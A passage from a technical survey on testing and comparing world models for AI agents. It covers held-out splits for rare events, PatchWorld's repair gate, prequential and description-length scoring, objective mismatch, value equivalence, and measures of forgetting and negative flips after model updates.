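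The choice of episodes can also bias the test towards success. Lehmann and colleagues replayed Tycho's final program for one game over the successful attempt at each of seven levels, and the verifier accepted all 394 transitions it graded. The replay left out 74 transitions from three abandoned attempts, and the agent had never lost the game outright, so the program's rule for losing went untested. They suggest a stronger audit that would start the program and the real game from the same point and compare the results of moves the agent never made. That requires a copy of the environment to experiment on, which an agent usually lacks.

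### Keeping rare events in the test

An event that is rare in the recorded data can still decide whether a plan works. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied language models that write a game's rules as code for a planner to search. The acceptance gate passes a program that predicts every transition in a sample of random games. He left one rule out of the description of a small board game, a tiebreak that compares the players' remaining pieces when the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of competently played ones.

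A program without the tiebreak passed the gate and was right about more than 98 per cent of the states its planner visited. But over 4,800 games it won 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent when both sides had them. The chance that $N$ random games all miss a rule that appears in a fraction $r$ of them is

$$(1-r)^N.$$

A test of 20 games misses this tiebreak 60 per cent of the time, and one of 100 games misses it 8 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of catching it takes 119 games.

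Adding games played with a purpose to the test can be more efficient than adding random ones. Aguilar Martín built a second game, with hidden information, in which a faulty model passed 2,000 random games without a mismatch and then lost every game it played. When he replaced one of the 2,000 with a game played by a competent planner, the test found four mismatches and rejected the model. His planner had the true rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have, but the agent can still hold back some episodes in which it was pursuing a goal, as well as some in which it was exploring.

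Average error hides mistakes on rare events even when the test includes those events. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) trained a neural network on 12,000 random moves in a grid where the player must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Random moves rarely lead to picking up the key. The network's average error on whether the player was carrying the key was only 0.07, but its error at the moment of pickup was 0.67. There it predicted 0.19, and any value below 0.5 means "not carrying". The network therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal.

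One remedy is to group transitions by type and score each group separately. PatchWorld already groups them when it selects examples for the language model that writes the program. It reduces "take mug 1 from shelf 2" to "take an object from a receptacle", labels each outcome as a successful change, a failed action, an ending or a piece of information, and draws at most five examples from each combination of action type and outcome. When Bai and colleagues replaced this selection with random sampling, F1 fell by 0.20 and task success by 12.9 percentage points. *Mind-Studio* (2026) also favours rare, revealing transitions when its language model writes programs, and then keeps the program that scores best on a held-out part of the record.

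The test can use the same groups. Suppose a held-out set has 990 ordinary moves and 10 key pickups, and a candidate correctly predicts all the moves but none of the pickups. Its accuracy is 99 per cent over all transitions but 50 per cent when averaged over the two groups. The first figure estimates how often the model will be right if conditions stay the same, and the second shows that it lacks a rule for pickups. Both are worth reporting, although with only ten pickups, each prediction changes that group's score by ten percentage points.

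Random splitting may also leave a rare event out of the test. If five episodes contain a pickup and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of being held out, there is a 33 per cent chance that none will be held out ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). The agent should choose which of these episodes to hold out, keeping some on each side of the split.

Testing predictions about events missing from the record requires another source of expected outcomes. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, wrote the true rules of their test worlds, so they could check every branch of a program against those rules, including unusual cases such as an empty queue. Their ordinary gate checked only that a program ran and kept certain quantities within bounds. When a small language model wrote the code, this gate accepted every program, although none was right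 on all branches.

### How PatchWorld accepts a repair

PatchWorld divides its instances 60/20/20. The language model writes the first program from the training episodes, the repair loop uses the validation episodes, and Bai and colleagues report results on the test episodes. Each repair round replays the current program over the validation episodes and collects its errors. The language model then proposes several replacement programs, and PatchWorld scores each by

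$$\text{Score}(c;B)=\sum_{e\in\mathcal E(c;B)}\Big(1+\tfrac14\,\sigma(e)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal E(c;B)$ is the set of errors that program $c$ makes on the replayed episodes $B$, and $\sigma(e)$ is the severity rank of error $e$. A crash ranks above a badly worded observation. The best candidate replaces the current program only if its score is lower, or if the scores are equal and it makes fewer errors. If no candidate qualifies, the loop stops.

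Suppose the current program makes ten errors of rank 2 and scores 15. A candidate with eight errors of rank 4 scores 16, so PatchWorld rejects it even though it makes fewer errors. The rule compares totals, so an accepted repair may break some transitions that used to work, provided it fixes enough others.

In one maze repair, the first program treated any observation containing the word "Success" as the end of the game, but the opening instructions contained that word in an example. The repaired program recognised endings more strictly and made 109 validation errors instead of 127, so PatchWorld accepted it.

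Only the test episodes are held out in the sense used here. In each round, the repairing model receives up to 16 validation errors, each with the input, the expected output and the program's actual output. It could therefore write special cases for those errors and lower the validation score without learning anything general.

On Wordle, the fall in validation errors was a poor guide to test performance. With the language model Mimo-v2.5, repair cut validation errors from 462 to 10, but the program's token F1 on the test episodes was only 0.47. With Qwen3-Coder, repair barely reduced the errors, from 475 to 446, yet the program scored 0.58. The repairs may have fitted the validation games too closely, or validation errors and token F1 may measure different things, since the validator also checks the program's internal state.

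A safer design would divide the validation episodes in two. The repairing model would receive errors from one part, and the gate would score candidates on the other without revealing the answers. This leaves less data for each purpose. Even a hidden set also becomes less reliable when it is used to choose among many candidates, a statistical problem that a later section discusses.

Bai and colleagues also ran PatchWorld without the repair loop, and F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.60 and task success from 72.9 to 65.0 per cent. Both falls are larger than the reported variation between repeated runs, so the loop probably helps. But without the loop the agent uses the first program, so this comparison removes the counterexamples and the search over several candidates as well as the gate. Measuring the gate's contribution would require keeping the repair rounds but accepting every proposed patch.

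### Scoring each observation before learning from it

A fixed split withholds data that an agent with a short record can hardly spare. Prequential evaluation avoids this by using each observation first as a test and then as training data. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) credits the method to the statistician Philip Dawid, who described it in 1984. With the logarithmic score, the total is

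$$\sum_t -\log_2 p\big(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,\hat\theta_t\big),$$

where $\hat\theta_t$ is the model fitted only to observations up to step $t$.

Take a door that opens on the first two pulls and stays shut on the third. One model always gives "opens" a probability of one half, so it scores 3 bits. A second model learns the probability from experience. Fitted to all three pulls, it settles on two thirds and scores 2.75 bits, which looks better. To score it prequentially, let it estimate the probability as (openings + 1) / (pulls + 2) before each pull:

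- Before the first pull it gives "opens" 1/2, and the door opens.
- Before the second it gives "opens" 2/3, and the door opens.
- Before the third it gives "opens" 3/4, so "stays shut" gets 1/4, and the door stays shut.

The product of these probabilities is 1/12, so the score is 3.58 bits. The flexible model now loses because the score includes the pulls it spent learning. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) shows that for Bayesian models this total equals the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values. In our example, averaging $p^2(1-p)$ over every $p$ from 0 to 1 also gives 1/12. According to *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), picking the model with the lowest prequential score should typically lead to the correct choice as data accumulate.

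Haug (2022) notes in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that the method makes a model look worse than a held-out test does, because early mistakes stay in the total. To reduce this effect, one can score only a recent window or give old errors less weight. Outcomes may also arrive late. If an agent sends an email on Monday and gets a reply on Friday, it must not use the reply to update its model until Friday, and it must score the prediction it made on Monday.

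An agent that compares each prediction with the next observation gets the incumbent's prequential score without extra work. The candidate is harder to score because the language model that wrote it has already seen the record. We could ask the language model for a program based on the first ten observations, test it on the next ten, and repeat to the end of the record. But each round would produce a different program, so the total score would measure the method of writing world models rather than the candidate. Lehmann and colleagues draw a similar distinction about Tycho's 394 correct transitions. The figure measures how well the finished program fits, and the earlier versions that the agent used to choose its moves may have been less accurate.

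### Charging a model for its length

Minimum description length needs no held-out data. It treats a model as a way of compressing the record and prefers the model that gives the shortest total message:

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model. The second is the number needed to write down the observations, given the model's predictions. A lookup table reduces the second term by storing the observations in the model, which increases the first.

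Suppose a player moves around an 8 by 8 grid, and the record holds 100 different combinations of position and arrow key with their results. Naming one of 64 cells takes 6 bits, and naming one of four keys takes 2. Compare two models:

| | Lookup table | Rule: "move one cell unless at the edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 entries × 14 bits = 1,400 | 40 characters × 8 bits = 320 |
| Number of errors | 7 bits | 7 bits |
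| Corrections | none | 3 errors × 13 bits = 39 |
| Total | 1,407 bits | 366 bits |

Each table entry takes 14 bits, with 6 for the starting position, 2 for the key and 6 for the resulting position. The rule gets three transitions wrong, perhaps because it omits an obstacle. Correcting each error takes 13 bits, with 7 to identify it among the 100 transitions and 6 to give the right result. Even with these corrections, the rule has a much shorter description length than the table, but an exact replay test would accept the table and reject the rule.

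The preference depends on having enough data. With only 20 transitions, we could list the results in order using 120 bits, which is shorter than the 320-bit rule. It also depends on the language we write the model in. A rule that takes 40 characters in one programming language may take 400 in another, or a single word if a library already contains it. For a neural network with millions of weights, the length of the model is even harder to define. The prequential score avoids this problem because it is the length of the data when each observation is encoded using predictions from the earlier ones, so nobody has to write down the weights.

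Agents for ARC-AGI-3 use description length only as inspiration. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) replaces the calculation with repeated requests to simplify the program while it still passes replay. Rodionov likewise says his simplification prompts do not formally minimise any length. Because these agents require perfect replay first, they could not accept the shorter rule in our example until its three errors were fixed.

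### When better predictions lead to worse decisions

The methods described so far score predictions by how closely they match observations. Bai and colleagues also tested whether better predictions led to better actions. In their procedure, a language model proposes a default action and up to four others. The list also includes actions the environment offers, for a total of at most eight. The world model predicts the observation that would follow each action. A language model then uses these predictions to choose, keeping the default unless an alternative looks clearly better.

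The experiments compared two versions of PatchWorld with Word2World, a language model fine-tuned to predict the next observation, and with four systems that write world models as code. One version of PatchWorld relies on its rules alone, and the other also looks up observations it has seen in training.

| World model | Token F1 | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.4% |
| Word2World | 0.85 | 63.5% |
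| PatchWorld with lookup | 0.69 | 72.9% |
| Language model given examples | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 69.3% |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| PatchWorld, rules only | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| POMDP Coder | 0.50 | 74.5% |
| GGP-CWM | 0.29 | 69.3% |

Adding lookup to PatchWorld raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.69 but lowered success from 76.4 to 72.9 per cent. Word2World predicted text best but led to the lowest success rate. Across the eight models, the correlation between F1 and success is about −0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

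For example, suppose the true observation after trying a drawer is "the drawer is locked". A model that predicts "the drawer is open" gets three of the four words right and has an F1 of 0.75. A model that predicts "it won't open" scores 0, even though its prediction would guide the agent correctly. Text environments also repeat many stock phrases, so a model can get most of its F1 from words that would appear whatever the agent did.

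The evidence that lookup harms decisions is weaker than the averages suggest. About two thirds of the 3.5-point fall in success comes from the maze environment, where success dropped from 100 to 83.3 per cent. Every success rate reported for the mazes is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six test mazes and the drop may reflect a single failure. The safer conclusion is that a large gain in F1 brought no gain in success. Adding the same lookup table to PoE-World and WorldCoder also raised their F1, by 0.15 and 0.08, and changed success by about one point in either direction.

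Word2World did poorly, but models of this kind may still be useful to agents. *From Word to World* (2025), which introduced the approach, reports that they lead to safer decisions and more efficient learning, but that the gains depend on how well the training data cover the agent's behaviour and on how complex the environment is.

### Objective mismatch

Researchers had already noticed this problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to find actions that earn more reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named it objective mismatch, because the model is trained to predict accurately but the agent needs it to choose good actions. They adjusted the last layer of a model used to control a cart balancing a pole, changing about 1 per cent of its parameters, to worsen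 control without worsening predictions. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood the model assigned to held-out data rose slightly.

That experiment shows that accurate but harmful models exist, though ordinary training may rarely produce them. Lambert and colleagues also compared 1,000 ordinarily trained cart-pole models. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when likelihood was measured on data from expert control. The trend disappeared on data spread over all possible states, most of which a competent controller never visits.

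More accurate prediction may help up to a point. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, gave further training to a neural world model for pushing a block into position. The first pass through the data cut prediction error by 32 per cent and raised success from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. Four more passes cut the remaining error by 11 per cent, but success ended at 94.7 per cent. There was still room for improvement in positions with little training data, where success was 89.2 per cent after the first pass and 87.5 per cent after the fifth. The test could not detect differences smaller than about four to seven percentage points, so the later passes may still have helped slightly.

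Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason the benefit might level off. Their planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest grid cell, so an error smaller than half a cell has no effect. Larger errors make the planner evaluate the wrong cell, and its success rate drops sharply.

Where the error falls within a prediction also matters. Six of the grid's twelve state variables affect the best action, and the other six, such as the position of a wandering object, do not. Wang and colleagues added noise to the irrelevant variables in one model and mainly to the relevant ones in another, until the two models' total errors differed by less than 1 per cent. The first model led to success 97 per cent of the time, and the second 37 per cent.

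They propose weighting the errors by relevance:

$$\text{DRPE}=\mathbb E\left[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right].$$

DRPE stands for decision-relevant prediction error. $H$ is the number of simulated steps, and $\hat s_{t,j}$ and $s_{t,j}$ are the predicted and true values of variable $j$. The weight $w_j$ is zero if the variable is irrelevant. An agent can compute DRPE from its record without running the planner. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.84 for DRPE and −0.25 for total error.

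Most of those 55 were artificial models with noise added deliberately. Among the seven that Wang and colleagues trained from data, neither measure ranked the models reliably. The model with the lowest DRPE succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, because it had dropped the irrelevant variables and its long simulations drifted away from its training data. The weights are also hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues knew which variables mattered because they had designed the world, and they failed when they tried to estimate the weights from data.

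### Value equivalence, and the trouble with scoring by decisions

Value equivalence takes the argument further by ignoring any prediction error that does not affect the agent's estimates of future reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the Bellman update, which estimates the worth of a state from the next reward and the worth of the state that follows:

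$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the rule for choosing the action $A$, $r$ is the reward, $v$ gives the value of each state, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent for a set of rules and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pair of rule and value function.

For example, suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and each room is worth 5. A model that always predicts the red room is wrong half the time, but it correctly values the door at 5 (with no immediate reward or discount). This supports scoring by decisions, because a model of limited size can use its capacity for distinctions that matter, and a test should not reject it for confusing two equally good rooms. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes earlier results in which such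 models outperformed conventional ones of the same capacity.

The weakness appears when the task changes. If the blue room becomes worthless, the door is worth 2.5, but the model still predicts 5. Grimm and colleagues prove that each added rule or value function can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the true one remains. With 10 states and 4 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. Four independent rules and five independent value functions leave at most 200 of them free, and ten independent value functions leave none. An agent that may face any task therefore needs an accurate model.

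Updates make this worse because they change how the agent behaves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) examines MuZero, a game-playing system whose model predicts rewards, values and moves without reconstructing what the player would see. The model was poor at evaluating ways of playing that it had not encountered in training. MuZero partly avoids the problem by steering its search towards familiar actions.

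Value-based scores can also favor the wrong model when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or one worth 0, with equal probability. We draw one outcome from the model and square the difference between its value and the value of the real outcome, so lower scores are better. The true model scores 50 on average, because the two values agree half the time and differ by 10 the other half. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 gets a better score of 25, even though that state never occurs. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that a family of such scores, including MuZero's, has this bias when the model is probabilistic. Drawing several outcomes from the model and subtracting their variance corrects the bias for choosing a model, but learning accurate values requires a further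 change.

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that search results and terminal output are too unpredictable to be worth simulating when the agent can run the real tool. Instead of observations, their model predicts whether a proposed step will advance the task, reduce uncertainty or waste effort, and it rewrites wasteful steps. It raised average scores on six benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative they tried. But replay cannot check such a model directly, because the record shows what the tools returned but not whether each step was worthwhile. Sun and colleagues had another language model label the steps after reading the completed episodes.

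This difficulty affects any attempt to score decisions from a record. If a candidate recommends an action the agent did not take, the record does not show what would have happened. Scoring predictions requires only the actions the agent did take, and a mismatch identifies a particular transition for the agent to investigate. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that no single score can suit every use of a world model, and a regression test must also protect uses the agent has not yet met. A sensible gate would therefore keep prediction as its basic test and report errors separately for the variables and events on which plans depend. Where the agent can act safely, it can then compare the two models' plans by trying them.

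## Measuring what an update has lost

A candidate model can have a better total score than the incumbent and still have lost something the agent needs. PatchWorld's repair rule would accept such a candidate. To find these losses, we score both models on the same old observations and compare the results by task or by case.

### Scores on earlier tasks

Suppose a model learns $T$ tasks in order, and after each one we test it on held-out data from every task. For an agent, a task might be one level of a game or one building. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the model's accuracy on task $j$ after it has learned task $i$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define backward transfer as

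$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big).$$

Each term takes the final accuracy on a task and subtracts the accuracy just after the model learned it. The sum leaves out the last task because nothing came after it. Here is an example with three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after learning the task | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| After learning task 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
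| Change | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The backward transfer is (−0.20 + 0.05) / 2 = −0.075. This average understates how much worse the model has become at task 1, and the improvement on task 2 doesn't help an agent that has to return to task 1. It makes sense to report the change on each task alongside the average.

The starting point of the comparison also matters. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the best score the model ever had on the task:

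$$f_j^k=\max_{l<k}R_{l,j}-R_{k,j}.$$

In their example, a model scores 0.7 on the first task after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three tasks. Backward transfer for the first task is −0.2, but forgetting is 0.3, because the model improved before it declined. If the agent has kept its old versions, forgetting is more useful because it shows how much better one of them was on the first task.

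Papers define these measures differently, so their figures can't be compared without checking the formulas. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) sets a minimum of zero on forgetting for each task, so a gain on one task cannot offset a loss on another. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) reverses the sign of backward transfer, so that larger values mean more forgetting, and includes the last task in the average. If accuracy on task 1 in our example was never above 0.90, the four definitions give −0.075, 0.075, 0.10 and 0.05 for the same results.

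A backward transfer near zero can also mean that the model learned too little to have anything to forget. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model that had near-zero backward transfer over a stream of 1,000 tasks but an accuracy close to chance. Another model had a more negative score but was still learning and accurate. Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, to detect this failure to learn. They train a reference model on all the data so far at once, then subtract the updated model's accuracy on the newest task from the reference model's.

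None of these formulas depends on where the model keeps its knowledge. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) applies backward transfer to agents that update an external memory. It compares an agent's score on each task just after processing it with the score on the same task $t$ updates later, which shows whether losses come at once or build up. The same comparison works when the model is a program. For the AR25 repair, the score on the first level changed by −0.94.

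### Counting the cases that broke

An average over one task can hide losses in the same way as an average over several. The remedy is to compare the models case by case and count negative flips, the cases that the incumbent gets right and the candidate gets wrong. Suppose we test both models on 1,000 recorded transitions, and accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
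|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Incumbent wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The candidate has lost 40 correct predictions and gained 60. The two accuracies would be the same if it had lost none and gained 20, or lost 80 and gained 100, so we could not have worked out these counts from the accuracies alone.

Two versions of the negative flip rate are in use. One divides the 40 losses by all 1,000 cases, which gives 4 per cent, and the other divides them by the 900 cases the incumbent got right, which gives 4.4 per cent. Subtracting the first version from the 6 per cent of cases gained gives the 2-point rise in accuracy. The second version is the chance that a prediction that was correct before the update is now wrong.

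The two versions are close here because the incumbent was usually right, but they can be far apart when the incumbent is weaker. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used fixed prompts to have successive versions of four language model families grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, then compared the grades with human ones. With a simple grading prompt, the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini had a regression rate of 28.0 per cent, which they describe as the share of the older model's correct judgements that the newer one lost.

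The 28 per cent must be a share of all pairs, not of the pairs the older model judged correctly. They report that the older model was right on 56 per cent of pairs in one year's data and 60 per cent in the other, so losing 28 per cent of its correct judgements would lower accuracy by 17 points at most. Accuracy fell by 20 and 22 points. The update therefore lost nearly half of what the older model had got right.

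The same correction makes an apparently good update look worse. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised accuracy by 13 points on one year's data and 17 on the other, with a regression rate of only 6.7 per cent. But Llama 3 was right on only 23 to 24 per cent of pairs, so the update lost more than a quarter of Llama 3's correct judgements. Yu and colleagues also warn that switching back to the older model would give a regression rate of 21.8 per cent. Those losses are the pairs that the upgrade corrected. Any update that raises accuracy corrects more pairs than it gets newly wrong, so reversing it will lose more than the update did.

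### How much recent updates lose

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips in five updates to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, and had each model always choose its most probable next token, so that its answers were reproducible. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and every comparison had negative flips. These five show the range:

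| Update and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Correct answers lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, MBPP (programming) | +2.8 points | 40 of 296 | 13.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 | 29.1% |
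| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 | 55.2% |

The change in accuracy is a poor measure of how many answers an update loses. Gemma improved a lot on MMLU-Pro while Llama declined slightly, but both lost nearly the same share of answers.

Sheng and Lu mainly tested whether any signal could predict which answers an update would break. They tried signals from one model, such as its confidence, and signals that compare the two versions, such as how far the probability of a given answer had moved. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Low confidence by the new model scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. Comparisons between versions helped more often on programming and harder mathematics, but no signal was best everywhere.

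Those MMLU-Pro figures cover only questions the old model had answered correctly, and identifying those questions requires knowing the answers. On all the questions, the same signal scored only 0.59 to 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. In three trials, this changed accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. They had picked the signals after seeing the results.

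An agent with a record can find flips on recorded cases by running both models, so it doesn't need to predict them. A signal that reliably predicted flips would be useful in situations missing from the record, where the agent might fall back on the incumbent when the candidate looked risky. Based on these results, the agent has no signal it could trust for this without first checking it on the update in question.

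Updates to other components, such as the retriever that finds relevant passages for a question, lose successes too. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a long-established word-matching retriever, with three neural retrievers and tested them on three collections of questions. On one collection, a neural retriever called E5 found a relevant passage among its top ten for 2,959 of 3,452 questions, compared with 1,600 for BM25. E5 still missed 63 of those 1,600, or 3.9 per cent. When only the top passage counted, E5 lost 28.6 per cent of BM25's successes.

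The flip rate also depends on what counts as a success. Some questions in the HotpotQA collection need several passages. The three retrievers lost 1.9 to 2.4 per cent of BM25's successes when Irankhah and Arif required only one relevant passage in the top ten, and 12.3 to 17.3 per cent when they required every relevant passage. Similarly, a test of a world model that checks only whether the player survived a move will find fewer flips than one that checks the whole frame.

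### Running the incumbent against itself

Some flips would happen without any update. If a model's output varies between runs, a second run of the same model will get some cases wrong that the first got right. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the incumbent gets case $i$ right. Between two independent runs, the expected number of negative flips is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

Suppose the incumbent in our example always gets 860 of the 1,000 cases right, always gets 60 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 80. Its accuracy is 90 per cent on average. A rerun will lose about 20 correct predictions (80 × 0.25) and gain about 20. So perhaps half of the candidate's 40 losses are what we would expect from running the incumbent twice. The easiest way to check is to run the incumbent twice and report its flips against itself beside the candidate's.

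Testers have to compare the rerun case by case, because a model can lose 20 correct answers and gain 20 others with no change in accuracy. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on one year's data and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, which shows that the changes in accuracy between versions were not due to random variation. But we can't tell from this check how many of the individual regressions were noise.

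Irankhah and Arif did check the individual results. Rerunning BM25 reproduced its top 50 passages exactly for every question, so random variation could not explain any of the flips. They then made small changes to BM25's settings to see how many flips a trivial update would cause. Two such changes lost 20 and 23 of the 1,600 successes, compared with 63 to 97 for the neural retrievers. This second baseline is useful when world models are deterministic programs, because rerunning them never produces a flip. For a neural network, one can retrain the incumbent with a different random seed.

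Subtracting the baseline from the candidate's total gives a rough estimate of the number of real losses, but it doesn't show which cases they are. To find out, we can run both models several times on each flipped case. If the incumbent is right in ten runs out of ten and the candidate in two, the candidate is almost certainly worse at that case. If the counts are six and four, we can't tell whether it is worse.

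Rerunning the models will not reveal noise in the record. If a door jammed once and the incumbent has a special rule that reproduces the jam, a candidate without that rule will get the transition wrong on every rerun, even though it may well be the better model.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing about a four-option question will still be right a quarter of the time. If it guesses luckily before an update and unluckily after it, we count a negative flip although it has lost no knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how often this happens. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options, it makes one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong answers. With accuracy $a$ before the update and $a'$ after it, the expected share of all cases that flip through guessing alone is

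$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a').$$

Suppose a model answers four-option questions with 70 per cent accuracy both before and after an update, and 12 per cent of all answers go from right to wrong. Guessing accounts for (0.30 / 3) × 0.30 = 3 per cent, so the estimated loss is 9 per cent.

The formula assumes that the guesses before and after the update are independent, but versions of one model may share habits, such as a preference for the first option. Sheng and Lu's results on GPQA, a hard four-option benchmark, suggest that this matters. The old version of Mistral got 126 of 448 questions right, and the update lost 38 of them, while the formula predicts 76 such flips from guessing alone. For each of the five updates, the formula predicts more flips than Sheng and Lu observed, so it would show no real loss. Models that are barely above chance have little to lose, but the correction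 may also miss some real losses.

Guessing evenly among the possible outcomes is also a poor description of how a world model gets lucky. A better check is to take a model that always predicts "nothing changes", run it on the record, and note which of the incumbent's correct predictions it also gets right. If the candidate gets those wrong, that is weaker evidence that it has forgotten a rule than if it gets the others wrong.

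### Where the losses fall

An overall flip rate can hide a loss concentrated in one group, just as overall accuracy can. Suppose the record in our example contains 50 key pickups and the incumbent predicted all of them correctly. If all 40 lost predictions are key pickups, the candidate has lost 80 per cent of the successes in that group, but the overall flip rate is still 4.4 per cent.

Harmon and colleagues found an uneven pattern of this kind in language models. They compared almost 30 models before and after further training on 12 benchmarks, and corrected for guessing. They call the share of answers that went from wrong to right backward transfer, which is a different quantity from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, since losses do not reduce it. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to follow instructions had these effects, as shares of all questions:

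| Category | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| All categories | 10.8% | 11.4% |

The model became much better at mathematics and much worse at culture, although the overall figures suggest little net change. The culture category consists of only two tasks, understanding sports and recommending films. The loss is real for those tasks, but it is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

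The study also includes something close to a comparison of the incumbent with itself. One model, INTELLECT-2, lost 1.3 per cent of answers and gained 1.4 per cent, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed it. Because the models' output was partly random, losses of around one per cent in this study may be mostly noise, but culture losses of 25 per cent are far above that level.

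A group's results can also appear to get worse because the model has changed how it expresses its answers. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on programming put their answers inside code or gave a number where the test expected a letter. Models specialised in code seemed to have forgotten a great deal in a chat format, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. Yu and colleagues had a language model classify the regressions in the Gemini Flash family. With a prompt that grades passages with a detailed rubric, it attributed 18.3 per cent of the regressions to a final score that contradicted the Gemini model's own sound reasoning. For a world model, the equivalent is a correct internal state with a faulty readout. It is worth reading a few flips in a group before treating them as forgetting.

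### When to accept a loss

Whether a flip matters depends on what the agent does with the prediction. Irankhah and Arif gave the retrieved passages to a language model and checked its answers on HotpotQA. Only 15 to 21 per cent of the retrieval flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, the model had already been answering wrongly with BM25's passages. The retrieval losses therefore did little damage overall, but in the 79 cases where the model had answered correctly, 76 answers became wrong.

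An agent can make the same distinction by checking which flips affect the plans it would choose. Losing a prediction about a decorative light may do no harm, but if the robot no longer predicts that a balloon will burst on the ceiling, it may ruin a task it cannot restart. A flip that is harmless for the agent's present tasks may matter for later ones, so it should stay in the report.

Some flips are acceptable because the old observation is a poor basis for prediction, as with the disconnected lever or the memorised jam. The agent should have evidence of this beyond the flip itself. Otherwise it could excuse any loss by claiming the world had changed.

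For losses that are real, the agent has to decide how many it will tolerate in exchange for what it gains. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, sets this limit explicitly. The task is to teach a model that answers questions about images to decline unanswerable ones, without giving up answers it already gets right. Zhang's method chooses the threshold for declining on separate data, so that losses there stay within a fixed budget. On 5,626 answerable test questions, the options were:

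| Method | Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | – | 54.6% |
| Budget of zero | 0 | 61.9% |
| Budget of 0.5% | 8 | 74.1% |
| Same detector, no budget | 298 | 92.2% |

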